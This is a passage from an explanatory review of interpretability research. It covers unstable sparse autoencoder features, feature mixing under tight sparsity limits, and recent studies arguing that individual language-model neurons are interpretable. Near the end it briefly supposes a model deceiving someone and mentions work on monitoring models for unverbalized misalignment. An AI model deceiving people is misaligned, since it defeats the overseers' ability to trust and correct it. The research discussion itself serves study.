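These figures are usually cited against SAEs, but they also count against the idea that trained features stay close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions had moved little after 5% to 10% of training, when reconstruction was already good, and suggested that SAEs may succeed mainly through small adjustments. If two features start from unrelated directions and each moves as far towards the same true direction as the 0.8 limit allows, their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Features that match at 0.7 must normally have moved further than the limit allows.

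Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* offers a way to reconcile the two findings. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but separately trained TopK SAEs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. An SAE whose reconstruction error has stopped improving may therefore still have features that depend mostly on their initialization.

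Features that appear in only one of two SAEs can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a description about characters inside longer words. An SAE can evidently miss features that people would find interpretable.

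Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features recur across SAEs, using 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than in the earlier study, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

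Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features activated less often and were more likely to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Unstable features can still cover a stable region as a group. Suppose the model uses every direction in a plane. Three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can represent any point in that plane without negative activations, and so can three pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features in different SAEs occupied similar regions of the space. For such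 features, it makes more sense to interpret the region than to label each direction.

*Position* argues that researchers should routinely measure and report agreement between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter theoretical standard, under which separate training runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its features. But agreement alone can't establish that the model learned a feature, because a feature for the word "cat" could appear in every run even if the model's weights were random.

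### Too few active features

An SAE can also learn consistent but wrong features if its designer allows too few to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE improves its reconstruction by mixing concepts that tend to occur together.

For example, let d and g be perpendicular unit vectors representing dogs and grass. Half the dog pictures have no grass and produce activity d, while the other half include grass and produce d + g. Suppose the SAE may use only one feature per picture. If that feature points along d, the squared error is 0 without grass and 1 with it, for an average of 0.5. If it points along 0.85d + 0.53g, the errors are about 0.28 and 0.11, for an average of 0.19. Training to reduce this error will therefore push the feature toward the mixture. The mixed feature is also more active on dogs with grass (1.38) than on dogs alone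 (0.85), so its top-activating examples would all show dogs with grass.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE mixes features together when it is allowed even slightly fewer active features than the data contains. They generated artificial activations from five features, with an average of two active at a time. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE allowed an average of two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution and mixed the fifth feature into the other four. When they made the fifth feature occur with the others less often than chance, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

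In a larger example with 50 features, 11 were active on average, but the SAE could use only 5 at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same limit, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one. A limit that is too low can't explain the failures with 3,200 artificial features, because Korznikov and colleagues set the number of active features correctly.

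Some other benchmarks can have the same flaw. Chanin tested an SAE built from true features by measuring how well ablating its features removed an unwanted correlation from a probe. This SAE ranked below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs.

Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, although many features in the artificial data remained correct. For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right number of active features partly from how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activity, since a clean feature should be unrelated to most inputs. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this measure and probing performance both suggested about 200 active features per token, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. There may be no single best number, though, because with 750 active features in Gemma, some directions seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

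## Can single neurons be interpreted after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because the top-activating examples of a language model's own neurons looked unrelated. For example, one neuron in a small model studied by Anthropic (2023) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In late 2026, several groups re-examined neurons and judged them much more interpretable. These groups had newer models and better tools, but they also used different evidence. Some ignored weak activations, and others focused mainly on what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

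Neurons would be convenient units of analysis if they were interpretable. They are already part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training a second network, using them introduces no reconstruction error, and they don't depend on an SAE's random starting weights.

### Counting each sign separately

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind these numbers preliminary.

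A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons described earlier are never negative, but most current language models use gated neurons, which can be. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative, so g works as a gate. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only about −0.3. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so a strong negative activation subtracts a multiple of w.

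Looking at the two signs separately makes sense because they have opposite effects on later layers. But a neuron that fired positively on ships and negatively on tax law would count as two clean poles, although most people would call it polysemantic. It would resemble the simplest case of superposition, in which a network stores two concepts as the positive and negative values of one number. If 90% of poles were clean, and poles were clean independently of each other, both poles would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

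Earlier scores were far lower. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 points out of 14, and that OpenAI's project on describing neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed at once, so the rise to 90% does not reflect progress alone.

In a long note, Cammarata says the 90% depends on choices that include how to treat weak activations and how to define "one thing". For example, one neuron fires most strongly on the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it responds to one thing or several depends on how many of the weaker activations one counts and how broadly one defines "one thing". Cammarata reports that including weak activations mostly adds related topics,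 and warns against treating the overall score as precise.

Some of the Titanic neuron's activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat". The software that classified the activations used only the preceding text, so it assigned these to a different function.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's examples could reasonably call it polysemantic.

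This explanation could be too easy to come up with, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics. It is more convincing when someone has watched the neuron during training and seen the intermediate step, as Cammarata reports doing. It would help to know how often judges find equally good chains for random pairs of topics. Even a real chain only explains how the neuron came to respond to those topics, and doesn't make it a good detector for any one of them.

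The essay also reinterprets older evidence from image classifiers. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception V1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, one might have expected neurons in the smaller networks to respond to unrelated things.

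That is a stronger argument than the audit scores, because only the architecture changed between the two networks. But it concerns an image classifier and doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a network.

### Grouping firings by what they do

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. To see how many of the experts' activations matter, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% at every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

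This tests weak activations more directly than the grades for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which measured only how well a label fitted them. It suggests that the model can do without most weak activations, at least on average, but a small rise in average loss could hide serious damage to a rarely used ability.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons produced each firing of a neuron and which later ones used it. They put a neuron's firings in the same "mode" if their circuits were similar. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

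Suppose a neuron fires on court rulings and on football scores, and in both cases later layers use it to predict a number. Grouping its activations by circuit might then show only one job, even though the passages cover two topics. Tigges and colleagues defend grouping by circuit, arguing that responses can look unrelated until one understands the computation they support. Their standard seems right for explaining the model's behaviour, but a neuron with one job by that standard could still be useless for detecting court rulings.

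### Ninety-five per cent accuracy against random text

AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This task is easier than it may sound, because the passages on which the neuron fired were compared with random text.

For a neuron described as firing on the Titanic, most random passages will be about unrelated topics such as gardening, tax law or football. The judge can reject nearly all of them even with an imprecise description, so "old ships" or "disasters" might score almost as well as "the Titanic". To separate these descriptions, the test would have to include passages about other shipwrecks, other disasters and perhaps a "titanic struggle" in a boxing match.

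Random text also makes the accuracy a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly but would also wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

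The other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, which increased the loss, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This undid 73% of the increase that could have been undone. A description that only got the topic right would probably do much worse, because the strength and timing of the activations also matter.

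New text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions include something that activates the neuron, but weaker evidence that they cover everything that does. Text written from the description "Colorado", for example, would never reveal that the neuron also fires, in rare cases, for tornadoes.

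### One neuron, two Johns

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28, near the end of the model, fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons like this, which fire on seemingly unrelated inputs, led researchers to give up on interpreting single neurons. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely next word. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that an automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

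They read a neuron's output with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Unlike vocabulary projection, which skips every later layer, the J-lens first estimates what those layers usually do to the vector. Leaving out normalization, and with W_U again standing for the unembedding matrix, the scores for a neuron's output vector w are

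s = W_U · J · w

The matrix J gives the average rate at which the final residual stream changes in response to small changes in the residual stream at the neuron's layer. If the later layers did nothing, J would leave w unchanged and the result would be the vocabulary projection. For the "John" neuron, the relevant vector is −w, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

Because J is an average, it can miss effects that vary between contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the gradients at some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each group of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

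Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim because it concerns only a neuron's output. The vector w is fixed, so a neuron can respond to any number of unrelated inputs and still add the same thing each time. Every neuron in the model could therefore add a single concept, even if the input lists were as varied as those Anthropic saw in 2023.

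A neuron's output may also have more parts than one interpretation covers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports that neurons that promote one coherent concept tend to have a few tokens with extreme scores in the vocabulary projection, while the weights of other neurons can be split into several interpretable components. The two results may be compatible, since several components can belong to one subject.

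It is also debatable whether "John" is one concept, since a saint and a piece of software share only the name. The neuron has a simple and accurate label for someone asking why the model wrote "John", but someone using it to detect discussions of hacking would get false alarms on Bible studies.

In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using both their top-activating passages and their outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this if what a neuron adds is clearer than what activates it, although the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

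### Are circuits of neurons small enough to read?

If neurons are useful units, a small number of them should account for a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They used attribution to choose the most important units, replaced all the others with their average activations and measured how well the model still preferred the right verb. Let m be the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. The faithfulness of a circuit is

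(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the difference when every unit has its average activation. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and m_none is 0, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made neuron circuits about as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features. Previous comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Nothing singles out individual coordinates there, just as in the residual stream. Using the activations of the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with a relative of LRP as the attribution method removed the rest of the gap.

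A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands, so Arora and colleagues also tried to interpret one. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used attribution to select 257 neurons. From these, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of their 50 questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

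These interventions are good evidence about the 23 neurons tested, but those neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions, so the results don't show what the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A single neuron isn't always the right unit, either. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are repeatedly important on the same prompts. They recorded the top five neurons in each layer for about ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance, and divided the resulting network into groups. They then tested each group by ablating it on new prompts.

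One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts where the group mattered, Shilov and colleagues ablated nearly all the other neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. The table shows how far the prediction moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. "A", "B" and "C" stand for three of the neurons.

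| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| Only A | 0.68 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The group is highly redundant. Neuron A produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

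So far, such groups explain only part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for their random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for twelve or more layers. The method uses only the last token of each prompt and is sensitive to the choice of data, so it probably misses many groups.

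### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that, counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

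The post then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In each of the four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

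A rising count makes a complete explanation harder, but it isn't direct evidence against Cammarata's 90%, because it doesn't make any single neuron less clear. If 90% of those 286,000 neurons had one main job, about 29,000 at every token would not. Even in a single layer, the largest Gemma 3 model needs several thousand neurons at each token. By comparison, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have fewer than 300 active features, although they reconstruct their layer only partly.

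The post also questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is present, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested it.

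### What would the labels explain?

The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model. Neurons may be easy to describe on ordinary web text but much harder to describe on the unusual inputs that safety researchers worry about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying random strings of words, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and novel patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. There is some support for this concern, since BERT's neurons appeared to have different meanings in different corpora. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

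Even accurate labels might not explain complex behaviour. When a language model sorted many of Shilov and colleagues' groups by function, 42.3% involved common phrases such as "make up", 19.5% suppressed particular tokens, and only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation. The method finds simple, frequent behaviours more easily, so these proportions may not be representative of the model as a whole. Even so, knowing which neurons complete the phrase "each other" does little to explain why a model deceived someone, which may depend on thousands of neurons over many tokens.

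Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates more on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and describing a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, such as the need to investigate incidents that have already happened. A clean label for each neuron would help such an investigation, but the investigator would still have to find out which neurons mattered and how they worked together in that case.
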